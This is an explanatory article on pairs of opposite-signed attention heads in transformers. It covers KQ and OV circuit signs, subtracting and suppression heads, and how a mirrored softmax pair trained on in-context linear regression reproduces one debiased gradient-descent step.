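# Pairs of opposite-signed attention heads in transformers

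## What are attention heads, and when do two of them have opposite signs?

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that moves information from one position in the input to another. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Researchers who examine trained transformers sometimes find two heads whose weights are nearly opposite, so where one head has a positive weight, the other has a negative weight of about the same size. Depending on where in the heads the signs differ, the two outputs either cancel, so the pair contributes nothing, or together compute something that neither head could compute alone.

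### Inside one head

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in its input. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and all the earlier layers' outputs. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128.

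Take position $j$, with vector $z_j$, and let $i$ run over the positions before it (in most language models, over $j$ itself as well). A head has four learned matrices, $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$. Multiplying $z_j$ by $Q$ gives a query. Multiplying each $z_i$ by $K$ gives a key, and the dot product of key and query is a score $s_{ij}$, which may have either sign. Most implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the key's length, which changes no signs. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

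$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{mj}}}$$

Multiplying each $z_i$ by $V$ gives a value. The head averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by $O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $j$. Heads in the same layer do this independently of one another, so with $h$ numbering the heads the whole layer amounts to

$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + \sum_h O^{(h)} \sum_i a^{(h)}_{ij}\, V^{(h)} z_i$$

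Softmax makes every attention weight positive and makes the weights at each position sum to one, so a head's output is $O$ times a weighted average of value vectors. The head cannot give an earlier position a negative weight, so it can subtract only if the minus sign comes from $V$ or $O$. It also cannot switch itself off by giving every position a weight of zero. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head with nothing relevant to attend to instead attends to a default token, such as the first one, whose value vector is small, so its output is small too.

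### Where the sign of a head lives

The four matrices only ever act in two combinations. Written out, the score is $s_{ij} = (Kz_i)^\top (Qz_j) = z_i^\top (K^\top Q)\, z_j$, and what the head adds at $j$ is $\sum_i a_{ij}\,(OV)\, z_i$. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, follow Elhage and colleagues in treating these products as the two circuits of a head:

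$$KQ = K^\top Q, \qquad OV = O\,V$$

The KQ circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes. (Many papers write QK and reverse the order of the factors, which only transposes the matrix.) We can study the two separately. If we record a head's attention weights on some input and hold them fixed, the rest of the head is a linear function that the OV circuit describes completely.

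We assign signs to these products, not to the individual matrices in them. Negating both $K$ and $Q$ changes the sign of every key and query but leaves every score the same, because $(-K)^\top(-Q) = K^\top Q$. Negating both $O$ and $V$ likewise leaves the output the same. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the one-dimensional case, where training adjusts two numbers but only their product has any effect.

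Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between $K$ and $Q$, or between $O$ and $V$, leaves the function of a multi-head attention layer unchanged. The sign flip is the case where that matrix is minus the identity. Apart from reordering the heads, these are the only changes that preserve the function, provided that the KQ and OV products have full rank and no two heads have the same KQ circuit. So you can't infer anything about how two ordinary heads behave just from finding that their query matrices are opposed.

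Many recent language models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) extends the analysis of such symmetries to this design. Flipping the sign of the shared $K$ preserves the KQ circuits only if $Q$ is also flipped in every head of the group. Two heads in a group can differ in their KQ circuits only through $Q$, and in their OV circuits only through $O$. Opposed query matrices therefore mean opposed KQ circuits within a group, which isn't guaranteed when heads have separate key matrices.

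A matrix has no single sign, so "opposite" needs a definition. Two heads form an opposite-signed pair when

$$KQ^{(2)} \approx -KQ^{(1)} \quad\text{and}\quad OV^{(2)} \approx -OV^{(1)}$$

In the regression models of He and colleagues, the part of each circuit that affects the prediction reduces to one number, which has a clear sign. For language models, which are more complicated, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues as a stand-in for the sign. If the OV circuit, traced from input token to output score, has mostly positive eigenvalues, then attending to a token tends to raise that token's own score, so the head copies. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying heads. They also saw hints of heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to the present token, and suggested that these may clear old information out of the residual stream. These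 heads have negative OV circuits but don't form opposite-signed pairs, because they have no mirrored partners.

### Do mirrored heads cancel?

Suppose that one head's scores for three earlier positions are 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A second head with the reversed KQ circuit has scores of −1, 0 and 1, so its weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The order of the weights is reversed, but they are all still positive. If the second head's OV circuit is also reversed, the layer subtracts the second average from the first, and the combined weights are 0.58, 0 and −0.58. A single softmax can't produce these weights, because its weights are always positive and sum to one. If only the KQ circuit were reversed, the layer would add the two averages, and the combined weights would be 0.76, 0.49 and 0.76.

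So only the attention that the two heads share cancels. Tran and colleagues prove that if the heads of a layer have pairwise distinct KQ circuits and their summed output is zero on every input of every length, then all their OV circuits must be zero. A nonzero matrix differs from its negative, so two mirrored heads with nonzero KQ and OV circuits cannot cancel on every input. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves the corresponding independence of heads when only a single number at the final position is visible, as in the regression models.

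A mirrored pair can still cancel exactly on some inputs. When all the scores at a position are equal, both heads spread their attention evenly and their outputs sum to zero. The theorem also sets no lower limit on the size of the remainder when cancellation is incomplete. Two heads with very small KQ circuits attend almost evenly everywhere, so most of what they write cancels. Whether the remainder justifies two heads depends on what it computes.

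### Three kinds of opposition

Papers describe heads as opposed in at least three situations, and only one of them involves mirrored weights in the full sense.

In an opposite-signed pair, both of one head's circuits are reversed in the other. He and colleagues found such pairs in small transformers they trained for in-context learning, which is a trained model's ability to carry out a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Elhage and colleagues regard even copying an earlier token as a very primitive form of it. The regression models are trained on in-context linear regression. Each input sequence contains pairs of $x$ and $y$ that follow its own hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$.

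A subtracting pair consists of two heads that attend to much the same positions and write in opposite directions. Their KQ circuits need not be opposed. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, describe one such pair in each of three pretrained language models that they used, with frozen weights, to transcribe speech. The two heads share keys and values through grouped-query attention. For each value $v_i$, the second head's output matrix gives roughly $-\lambda$ times what the first head's gives, for some positive number $\lambda$. To that approximation the two behave like one head with effective attention

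$$a^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{ij}$$

which can be negative and need not sum to one. For instance, let the first head's weights be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the second's 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and $\lambda$ one half. The effective attention is then 0.5, 0 and 0, and the stray attention on the last two positions has gone. With identical attention and $\lambda$ equal to one, the pair would produce nothing at all. The suspicion of waste is fully justified in that case, and the theorem does not exclude it, since the two KQ circuits can now be the same.

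A suppression head sits in a later layer than the components it counteracts, so its input contains what they wrote to the residual stream. Two heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, and neither one's output enters the other's input. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a suppression head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. When earlier components favour a token that already occurs in the text, this head attends back to that token and lowers its score.

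*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces this sort of dependence to the weights. It examines a pair of name movers, which are heads that copy a name from the text into the prediction, and ten later heads they can influence. The better the name movers' output lines up with a later head's query weights, the more they tend to influence that head (correlation 0.82). The correlations for key and value weights are −0.25 and −0.26, which are indistinguishable from zero with ten heads. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with earlier heads changing where later heads attend.

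| | Attention | Output | Place in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-signed pair | KQ circuits reversed | OV circuits reversed | Same layer | Regression models of He and colleagues |
| Subtracting pair | Largely the same positions | Opposite directions | Same layer | Language models used for speech by Fedorchenko and Alumäe |
| Suppression head | Goes to a token that earlier components favour | Lowers that token's score | Later layer | GPT-2 Small head of McDougall and colleagues |

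Attention patterns alone are not enough to sort heads into these rows. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a measure that depends only on attention gives the same result for two heads that attend identically but write differently. Such a measure would therefore miss a subtracting pair. Outputs alone are not enough either. Fedorchenko and Alumäe note of their own pairs that opposite outputs do not by themselves show that one attention map subtracts from another. An opposite-signed pair with small KQ circuits is especially easy to misclassify. Both of its heads attend almost evenly, so on most inputs they look like two heads that attend to the same places and write opposite things. The reversal is visible only in the KQ circuits.

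### Ablation, and two meanings of "negative head"

Researchers usually find out what a head contributes by ablation, which means removing or replacing the head's output and measuring how the model's performance changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs so that the rest of the model still receives something typical.

Opposed heads make ablation results hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues discuss self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one, and suppression heads are one cause of it. Ablating the head that favoured a token leaves the suppression head with less to suppress, so the measured damage understates what the ablated head was doing. With subtracting pairs, ablation can instead overstate a head's effect. Removing one head leaves the other's output uncancelled, which can do far more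 damage than removing both.

The literature also uses "negative head" for two different things. In regression models, He et al. call a head negative if its KQ scale is below zero, which makes it attend most to the examples least like the query. McDougall et al. call a head negative if it mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens, and they include the "negative name movers" and "anti-induction heads" of earlier papers. The GPT-2 Small head is negative in this second sense, but it attends to the token that matches the current prediction, not to the one that matches least. From here on, "positive head" and "negative head" refer only to the sign of the KQ scale in the regression models, and "suppression head" refers to a language-model head that reduces the model's confidence in a token it favours.

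## Where do opposite-signed heads appear, and what do their weights look like?

The clearest opposite-signed pairs come from an experiment by He and colleagues (ICML 2025), who trained single-layer transformers with varying numbers of heads on in-context linear regression.

### The regression task

The hidden rule of each training sequence is a vector $\beta$ of $d$ numbers. He and colleagues draw every entry of $\beta$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The sequence contains $L$ examples. In each of them $x_\ell$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and

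$$y_\ell = \beta^\top x_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$$

where $\varepsilon_\ell$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After the examples comes one more input from the same distribution, the query $x_q$, without its $y$.

In the main experiments, $d = 5$, $L = 40$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. With $\beta$ scaled this way, $\beta^\top x$ has variance 1 for any $d$, so the noise has a tenth of the variance of the signal. A model that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of 1.1. Since $\beta$ changes with every sequence, the weights can't store $\beta$ itself, only a procedure for making a prediction from forty examples and a query.

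The input is a matrix with one column per position:

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_L & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_L & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each example takes up a single position, with its $x$ in the first five slots and its $y$ in the sixth. The query's sixth slot holds a zero as a placeholder, and the model writes its prediction there.

### The model and its training

The model consists only of one softmax attention layer, whose output is added to its input. He and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors in ordinary transformers, because a single layer has no problem with vanishing or exploding signals. They also leave out position encoding because the order of the examples carries no information. Each position attends only to earlier ones, so the query attends to the forty examples but not to itself.

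The prediction is the value in the query's sixth slot after the layer runs. This slot starts at zero, so the prediction is the sum of the heads' outputs in that slot.

Each head has four 6 × 6 matrices, for a total of 144 trainable weights, but many entries in the KQ and OV circuits don't affect the prediction. The last column of the KQ circuit multiplies the query's sixth slot, which is always zero, leaving 30 of the 36 entries. In the OV circuit, only the 6 entries in the bottom row write to the slot that holds the prediction.

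He and colleagues minimised the mean squared error with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. They started from the default random weights of the software library PyTorch and ran 500,000 steps, each on 256 new sequences, for a total of 128 million sequences. A run takes about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor and the code is public, so the experiment is easy to repeat. According to the paper, the findings are not sensitive to the optimiser, batch size, learning rate or how the data are generated.

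### Two numbers per head

Whatever the number of heads, the circuits of every head end up in approximately this form:

$$KQ^{(h)} = \begin{bmatrix} \omega^{(h)} I_d & * \\ 0 & * \end{bmatrix}, \qquad OV^{(h)} = \begin{bmatrix} * & * \\ 0 & \mu^{(h)} \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $I_d$ is the identity matrix, and the stars mark entries that never reach the prediction.

Of the 30 KQ entries that matter, 25 form a square block that connects the query's $x$ to the examples' $x$. The five diagonal entries of this block share one value, $\omega$, and the other twenty are close to zero. The remaining five KQ entries, which would let an example's $y$ affect how much attention it gets, are also close to zero. The head's score for an example is therefore $\omega\, x_\ell^\top x_q$, a multiple of the dot product. The five coordinates of $x$, which have the same distribution in the data, count equally in this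 score.

The OV circuit is simpler still. Of its six entries that matter, the five that would copy parts of $x$ into the prediction are near zero, and only $\mu$, which multiplies $y$, remains. A head thus takes a weighted average of the examples' $y$ values and writes $\mu$ times that average. Adding up the heads gives the whole model:

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mu^{(h)} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{e^{\omega^{(h)} x_\ell^\top x_q}}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e^{\omega^{(h)} x_m^\top x_q}}\; y_\ell$$

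Each term of this sum is a kernel regressor, which averages observed values with weights that depend on similarity to the query. The number $1/\omega$ acts as the bandwidth, which sets how far from the query an example can lie and still influence the estimate. Four numbers describe the predictions of a two-head model, although it has 288 trainable weights.

Within each head, $\omega$ and $\mu$ have the same sign, which He and colleagues call sign-matching. They sort heads by this sign. A positive head has $\omega > 0$, so it attends most to examples whose $x$ points in the same direction as the query, and it adds their average $y$ because $\mu$ is also positive. A negative head has $\omega < 0$, so it attends most to examples whose $x$ points the opposite way, and it subtracts their average $y$. Subtracting makes sense under a linear rule because, without noise, the $y$ at $-x_q$ is exactly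 minus the $y$ at $x_q$.

A dummy head has $\omega$ and the OV scale $\mu$ both near zero. If only $\omega$ were near zero, the head would still write $\mu$ times the plain average of the $y$ values.

### One, two and four heads

A model with one head can't contain a pair, but it gives a useful baseline. Its head has $\omega \approx 0.52$ and $\mu \approx 1.42$. He and colleagues compare $\omega$, the KQ scale, with $1/\sqrt{d}$ (0.45 for $d = 5$) from earlier theory on single heads, and the two roughly match. In the same theory, $\mu$ is near $\sqrt{d}$, or 2.24, when the number of examples is large, but the trained value with forty examples is well below that.

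A single head may come out positive or negative because the data are symmetric. For a given rule and query, a set of examples is as likely as the same set with every $x$ and $y$ negated. On the negated examples, a positive head makes the same prediction as a head with the signs of both $\omega$ and $\mu$ reversed would make on the original examples. The two heads therefore have the same average error.

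A model with two heads always ends up with one positive head and one negative head. He et al. found KQ scales of about 0.13 and −0.13, and OV scales of about 3.50 and −3.50. These heads fit the definition of an opposite-signed pair in every entry that affects the prediction. The starred entries don't affect it, so minimizing the loss doesn't require them to be mirrored.

The sizes have changed a lot from the single head. The KQ scale is a quarter of what it was and the OV scale is about two and a half times as large. To see what this does to attention, note that the dot product $x_\ell^\top x_q$ has a standard deviation of about 2.2 when $d = 5$. At $\omega = 0.52$, an example one standard deviation above zero gets about ten times as much attention as an example one standard deviation below. At $\omega = 0.13$ the ratio is only about 1.8. With attention this even, most of the pair's output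 cancels, and the large $\mu$ scales up the remainder. (What that remainder computes is the subject of the next section.)

In a model with four heads, He and colleagues found one positive head (head 2), two negative heads (heads 1 and 3) and a dummy head (head 4), rather than two such pairs. The three active heads have KQ scales of nearly equal size, again about 0.13. The OV scales of the two negative heads add up to about −3.5, which balances the positive head's 3.5.

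| Model | Positive heads | Negative heads | Dummy heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | One: $\omega \approx 0.52$, $\mu \approx 1.42$ | None | None |
| Two heads | One: $\omega \approx 0.13$, $\mu \approx 3.50$ | One: $\omega \approx -0.13$, $\mu \approx -3.50$ | None |
| Four heads | One: $\omega \approx 0.13$, $\mu \approx 3.5$ | Two: $\omega \approx -0.13$ each, $\mu$ adding up to about −3.5 | One: both near zero |

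Despite the different line-up, the four-head model makes the same predictions as the two-head model. Write $A_+$ for the average of the $y$ values under a KQ scale of 0.13, and $A_-$ for the average under −0.13. Heads 1 and 3 have the same KQ scale, so they have the same attention weights and both compute $A_-$. The prediction is

$$\hat{y}_q \approx \mu^{(2)} A_+ + \left(\mu^{(1)} + \mu^{(3)}\right) A_- \approx 3.5\,(A_+ - A_-)$$

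Only the sum of $\mu^{(1)}$ and $\mu^{(3)}$ appears here, so the predictions would be the same whether head 1 did nearly all of the subtracting or heads 1 and 3 shared it equally.

Training produces two balanced groups of heads, one positive and one negative. The active heads all have KQ scales of the same size, and the OV scales of the whole layer add up to about zero. With just two heads, one must therefore be positive and the other negative, with equal and opposite OV scales, which makes them a one-to-one pair. In larger layers, one group can have more heads than the other, and a head need not have a partner of its own. Heads 1 and 3 each subtract only part of what head 2 adds, so by the strict definition head 2 may not belong to any opposite-signed pair, although the negative group as a whole balances it.

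The same conditions explain why the two-head model has no dummy. If one head had an OV scale of zero, the zero-sum condition would force the other's to zero too, and the model would predict nothing. With three or more heads, one can have a scale of zero while the others still sum to zero. He et al. also saw dummy heads in some three-head runs, and whether one appears seems to depend on the random starting weights and the optimiser. In the four-head run, the dummy's KQ circuit looked chaotic early in training and then shrank to zero, while the other heads settled into their pattern early and kept it.

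He and colleagues summarize the limiting values as about 0.13 and 3.5 for every model they tried with at least two heads. They acknowledge that the exact KQ scale depends somewhat on the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, because the loss changes very little along a valley of solutions with different scales. We therefore shouldn't read these values as constants of the task. The signs, equal sizes and zero sum are more robust.

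### The earlier work of Cui and colleagues

Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024) had reported diagonal KQ circuits with both signs a year earlier, in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*. They studied nearly the same task, but without noise in their basic setting and with a query that can also attend to itself. Their main aim was to compare the error of one head with that of several.

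They trained a single-head model ten times to examine its weights. In nine runs, the KQ block was a multiple of the identity, with either a positive or a negative scale. The text reports five positive runs and four negative, but the captions of the two example matrices reverse these counts. Both signs are common under either count, as we would expect from the symmetry of the examples. He et al. credit this work with finding positive and negative diagonal patterns in two-head attention, but the signs reported in the January 2024 version come from these single-head runs.

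Sign-matching is already implicit in the single-head theory of Cui and colleagues. They fix the OV scale at some value $v$, with $v^2 > 2$, and ask which KQ circuit then gives the smallest error. As the number of examples grows, the answer approaches $1/v$ times the identity. The product of the two scales is then 1, so they must have the same sign. (In the single-head model of He and colleagues, with only forty noisy examples, the product is about 0.74.)

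Cui and colleagues prove that two heads with suitable weights achieve a lower loss than the best single head. They consider models in which one head has OV scale $2v$ and KQ scale $c/v$, and the other has OV scale $-v$ and KQ scale $(2c-1)/v$, for $c$ up to 1. At $c = 1$ both heads attend in the same way, and since $2v - v = v$, they are equivalent to a single head. Cui and colleagues show that $c = 1$ does not give the smallest loss, so some model with $c < 1$, where the heads attend differently, does better. They attribute the advantage to the negative weights that two heads can produce together.

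This result is weaker than it may look, at least on the question of opposite signs. The theorem assumes the minus sign on the second head; training did not produce it. If $v$ is positive, the second head's KQ scale is negative only when $c$ is below one half; when $c$ is between one half and 1, both heads favour examples similar to the query and differ only in how sharply, which is closer to a subtracting pair than to an opposite-signed one. The OV scales also add up to $v$, not zero. The proof shows that subtraction helps, but not whether the subtracted head should reverse its attention.

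The gain also depends on how wide the heads are. Cui and colleagues trained models that first map the input into 64 dimensions and then divide these among the heads. The prediction error fell from 0.190 with one head to 0.0077 with eight, but rose to 0.017 with sixteen and 0.049 with sixty-four. With sixteen heads, each has only four dimensions, so its KQ circuit has rank at most four and can't equal a multiple of the identity on five-dimensional inputs. He and colleagues avoid this limit by giving every head full-size matrices. The conference version, *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention* (Cui, Ren and colleagues, 2025), shows in its general comparison that the errors with one head and with several both shrink in proportion to one over the number of examples, with a smaller constant for several heads.

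He and colleagues started from random weights and left both circuits unconstrained, and the minus sign that Cui and colleagues had set by hand emerged during training. They also found that the active heads have KQ scales of equal size, that the OV scales sum to zero when there are more than two heads, and that the resulting predictor is close to one step of gradient descent.

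## What does an opposite-signed pair compute that one head cannot?

The two-head model of He and colleagues predicts with the difference between two weighted averages of the same $y$ values. When the KQ scales are small, both averages are close to the plain average of the $y$ values, so the subtraction removes that plain average. The remainder measures how $y$ changes in the direction of the query and is almost exactly what one step of gradient descent would compute. A single head can't remove the plain average, so it is less accurate when there are few examples.

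### From two softmaxes to one gradient step

Let $\gamma$ be the common size of the two KQ scales, $\mu$ the common size of the OV scales, and $s_\ell = x_\ell^\top x_q$ the dot product of an example with the query. The model predicts $\mu\,(A_+ - A_-)$, with

$$A_\pm = \frac{\sum_\ell y_\ell\, e^{\pm\gamma s_\ell}}{\sum_\ell e^{\pm\gamma s_\ell}}$$

For small $\gamma$ we can replace $e^{\gamma s}$ by $1 + \gamma s$. The numerator of $A_+$ becomes $\sum_\ell y_\ell (1 + \gamma s_\ell)$. The denominator becomes $L(1 + \gamma \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the dot products. Dividing by $1 + \gamma\bar{s}$ is nearly the same as multiplying by $1 - \gamma\bar{s}$. If we do that and drop everything of order $\gamma^2$, we get

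$$A_+ \approx \bar{y} + \frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(s_\ell - \bar{s}), \qquad A_- \approx \bar{y} - \frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(s_\ell - \bar{s})$$

The plain average $\bar{y}$ appears in both and cancels. The linear term has opposite signs, so subtracting doubles it:

$$\hat{y}_q \approx \frac{2\gamma\mu}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar{x})^\top x_q$$

Dropping the $\gamma^2$ terms introduces no error in $A_+ - A_-$. Swapping $\gamma$ for $-\gamma$ negates this difference, so it contains no even powers of $\gamma$, and the first correction to the linear term is of order $\gamma^3$.

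Now suppose we fit a linear rule $b$ to the examples by gradient descent on the squared error

$$\frac{1}{2L}\sum_\ell \left(b^\top (x_\ell - \bar{x}) - y_\ell\right)^2$$

At $b = 0$, the gradient is $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell (x_\ell - \bar{x})$. One step of size $\eta$ gives $b = \frac{\eta}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell (x_\ell - \bar{x})$, and the prediction $b^\top x_q$ is the formula above with $\eta = 2\gamma\mu$. He et al. call this debiased gradient descent because, unlike a plain gradient step, it first subtracts the mean of the example inputs.

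The trained weights fit this account well. With $\gamma = 0.1267$ and $\mu = 3.5006$, the step size is $2 \times 0.1267 \times 3.5006 = 0.887$. The theory predicts a best step of

$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{1 + (1+\sigma^2)\,d/L} = \frac{1}{1 + 1.1 \times 5/40} = 0.879$$

which is within one percent. The best step is below 1 because forty noisy examples give an unreliable estimate of the rule, and shrinking an unreliable estimate towards zero reduces its average error.

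A small case with three examples shows the cancellation. The $x$ values are −1, 0 and 1, and the rule $y = 2x + 10$ gives $y$ values of 8, 10 and 12. The query is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.13. The positive head's attention weights are 0.291, 0.331 and 0.377, and its average is 10.173. The negative head has the same weights in reverse order and an average of 9.827. The difference is 0.346, while the linear formula gives 0.347. Without the 10 in the rule, the averages are 0.173 and −0.173, and their difference is still 0.346.

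With an OV scale of 3.5, the pair outputs 1.21, whereas the positive head alone would output 35.6, almost all of it due to the constant. The correct value at the query is 12, of which 10 is the constant and 2 is due to the slope. The pair permanently removes the constant, which doesn't matter on the training data because every rule there passes through the origin. The output also falls short of 2 because a gradient step of about 1 suits inputs whose mean square is 1, and the mean square here is only two thirds.

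The example also shows where the centring comes from. If the inputs move to 0, 1 and 2 while the rule and the query stay the same, the $y$ values become 10, 12 and 14. Every dot product rises by 1, but adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax weights. Every $y$ rises by 2, which cancels between the heads, so the difference is still 0.346. A plain gradient step would change a great deal, because the average of $y_\ell x_\ell$ rises from 1.33 to 13.33. The pair centres the inputs because of how softmax works, whether or not centring helps on the task.

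### Why softmax makes the second head useful

Linear attention is a simplified design that uses the scores themselves as weights, with no exponential. In the regression task, a linear head with KQ scale $\omega$ and OV scale $\mu$ writes

$$\frac{\mu\,\omega}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\, x_\ell^\top x_q$$

This is a plain gradient step of size $\mu\omega$, so only the product of the two scales matters. Reversing both signs leaves the product, and therefore the head's output, unchanged. The same holds for full matrices, since each term in a linear head's output contains the KQ circuit once and the OV circuit once, so the two minus signs cancel and mirrored linear heads are duplicates. The task doesn't require a second head either, because a single linear head trained on it already learns the gradient step, as He and colleagues note from earlier work.

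Softmax breaks this symmetry because its weights stay positive even when the sign of the KQ circuit is flipped. Subtracting one head from the other restores a weight that is proportional to the score and can be negative.

He and colleagues turn this into a general construction that replaces each head of any $H$-head linear attention layer with two softmax heads. One has the original KQ circuit multiplied by $\gamma$ and the original OV circuit multiplied by $1/(2\gamma)$, and the other has them multiplied by $-\gamma$ and $-1/(2\gamma)$. For small $\gamma$, the $2H$ softmax heads reproduce the linear layer except for a term built from the mean of the input vectors. This term disappears if the vectors average to zero, and it is small in the regression task. He and colleagues describe this ability to imitate linear attention as greater expressive power, though for that task softmax attention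 needs two heads to do roughly what one linear head does.

### What one head does instead

A single softmax head is a kernel regressor (also called a kernel smoother or Nadaraya–Watson estimator). Most kernel regressors weight examples by their distance from the query. A softmax head uses the dot product instead, so an example equal to twice the query vector gets more attention than one equal to the query.

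The theory of the single head comes from Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*. They studied models that solve several regression tasks at once, and proved that, from suitable starting weights, training assigns each task to one head, which then acts as the best single head for that task. Several heads help in their setting because they divide up the tasks, with no subtraction involved. For one task, the best values are

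$$\omega^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{1 + e\,(1+\sigma^2)\,d/L}$$

With $d = 5$ and $L = 40$, $\mu^*$ is 1.63, so the finite number of examples explains most of the gap between the trained OV scale of 1.42 and the large-sample value of 2.24.

Why doesn't a single head use a KQ scale of 0.13, as the pair does? Its output would be

$$\mu\,\bar{y} + \frac{\mu\,\omega}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(s_\ell - \bar{s})$$

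The second part is the gradient step we want. To make the step as large as the pair's, the head would need an OV scale of about 7, so it would also write $7\bar{y}$. An average of forty $y$ values has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so this unwanted part would have a standard deviation of about 1.2. That is larger than the standard deviation of the quantity to be predicted, $\beta^\top x_q$, which is 1.

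A larger KQ scale allows a smaller OV scale and so reduces this error. But it also concentrates attention on fewer examples, so the chance variation in their $y$ values averages out less. A KQ scale of $1/\sqrt{d}$ best balances the two effects. The pair avoids this tradeoff because the plain average cancels, so it can keep its attention nearly even and still multiply the remainder by a large number.

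### How much error the second head saves

He and colleagues approximate the training loss by a formula in the KQ and OV scales alone. If we subtract the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which no predictor can avoid, we are left with the excess error:

$$E \approx \Big(1 - \sum_h \mu^{(h)}\omega^{(h)}\Big)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{d^k}{k!}\Big(\sum_h \mu^{(h)}\big(\omega^{(h)}\big)^k\Big)^2$$

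The first term is the part of the signal the model misses. The rest is the error from having only $L$ examples. In that error, the $k = 0$ term comes from the plain average of the $y$ values, the $k = 1$ term from the gradient step, and the higher terms from the curvature of the exponentials.

For one head, the sum over $k$ is $\mu^2 e^{d\omega^2}$. For an opposite-signed pair, every even term vanishes, including $k = 0$, and the sum is $4\mu^2\sinh(d\gamma^2)$. The hyperbolic sine is close to its argument when the argument is small, so shrinking $\gamma$ while keeping $2\gamma\mu$ fixed removes all the terms except $k = 1$. Minimising over the scales, with $c = (1+\sigma^2)\,d/L$, then gives

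$$E_{\text{one}} = \frac{e\,c}{1 + e\,c}, \qquad E_{\text{pair}} \to \frac{c}{1 + c} \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 0$$

In the main experiment, $c = 0.1375$, which gives an excess error of about 0.27 for one head and 0.12 for the pair, a ratio of 2.25. The ratio tends to $e$, about 2.72, when there are far more examples than dimensions. With very few examples it tends to 1, because both models do best by predicting values close to zero.

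The one-head formula is the pair's formula with $L$ replaced by $L/e$. By this approximation, a single head needs about 2.7 times as many examples as a pair to reach the same excess error. For example, a single head with forty examples does about as well as a pair with fifteen.

These numbers come from an approximation, which we can partly check because the error of a gradient step can be calculated exactly for normally distributed inputs. At the best step size, the excess error is 0.140 for a plain step, using the formula of He and colleagues, and 0.143 for the debiased step, using the corresponding calculation. The approximation is therefore about 0.02 too low for the pair. The two exact values also confirm that centring hardly matters on this data, and if anything does slight harm, since the inputs already have mean zero. The figure for one head is less certain, because the approximation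 is most accurate when the scales are small and the single head's KQ scale is four times the pair's.

The formula also shows why more than two heads don't help. All its terms are squares, so dropping every $k$ except $k = 1$ can only lower it. This leaves $(1-t)^2 + c\,t^2$, where $t$ is the sum of the products $\mu^{(h)}\omega^{(h)}$, and the smallest value of this expression is $c/(1+c)$. Under this approximation, no number of heads can do better than a pair with a very small $\gamma$.

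The two KQ circuits don't have to be opposed, either. Suppose the second head has a KQ scale of zero, so that it attends evenly, and an OV scale of $-\mu$. It then subtracts $\mu\bar{y}$, and the excess error again approaches $c/(1+c)$ as $\omega$ shrinks. But only one head now supplies the linear term, so its KQ scale must be twice as large for the same OV scale, and the $k = 2$ term no longer cancels. With OV scales of 3.5 and the trained step of 0.887, the approximate excess error is 0.140 for this arrangement and 0.121 for the mirrored pair. The main gain therefore comes from subtracting the plain average, and mirroring the KQ circuits adds a smaller gain.

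### Is the difference parametric versus nonparametric?

He et al. explain the gap differently, describing the single head as a nonparametric predictor and the multi-head model as a parametric one. They attribute a better "statistical rate" to the second head. A parametric method estimates a fixed number of coefficients, and its excess error usually falls in proportion to $1/L$. A nonparametric smoother doesn't assume a particular form for the rule, and its error usually falls more slowly, especially in many dimensions, because averaging over a wide neighbourhood flattens the rule and a narrow one contains few examples.

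Under the approximate loss, both excess errors fall at the same rate, $1/L$, for a fixed dimension and differ only by the factor $e$. Cui and colleagues also found the same rate with different constants.

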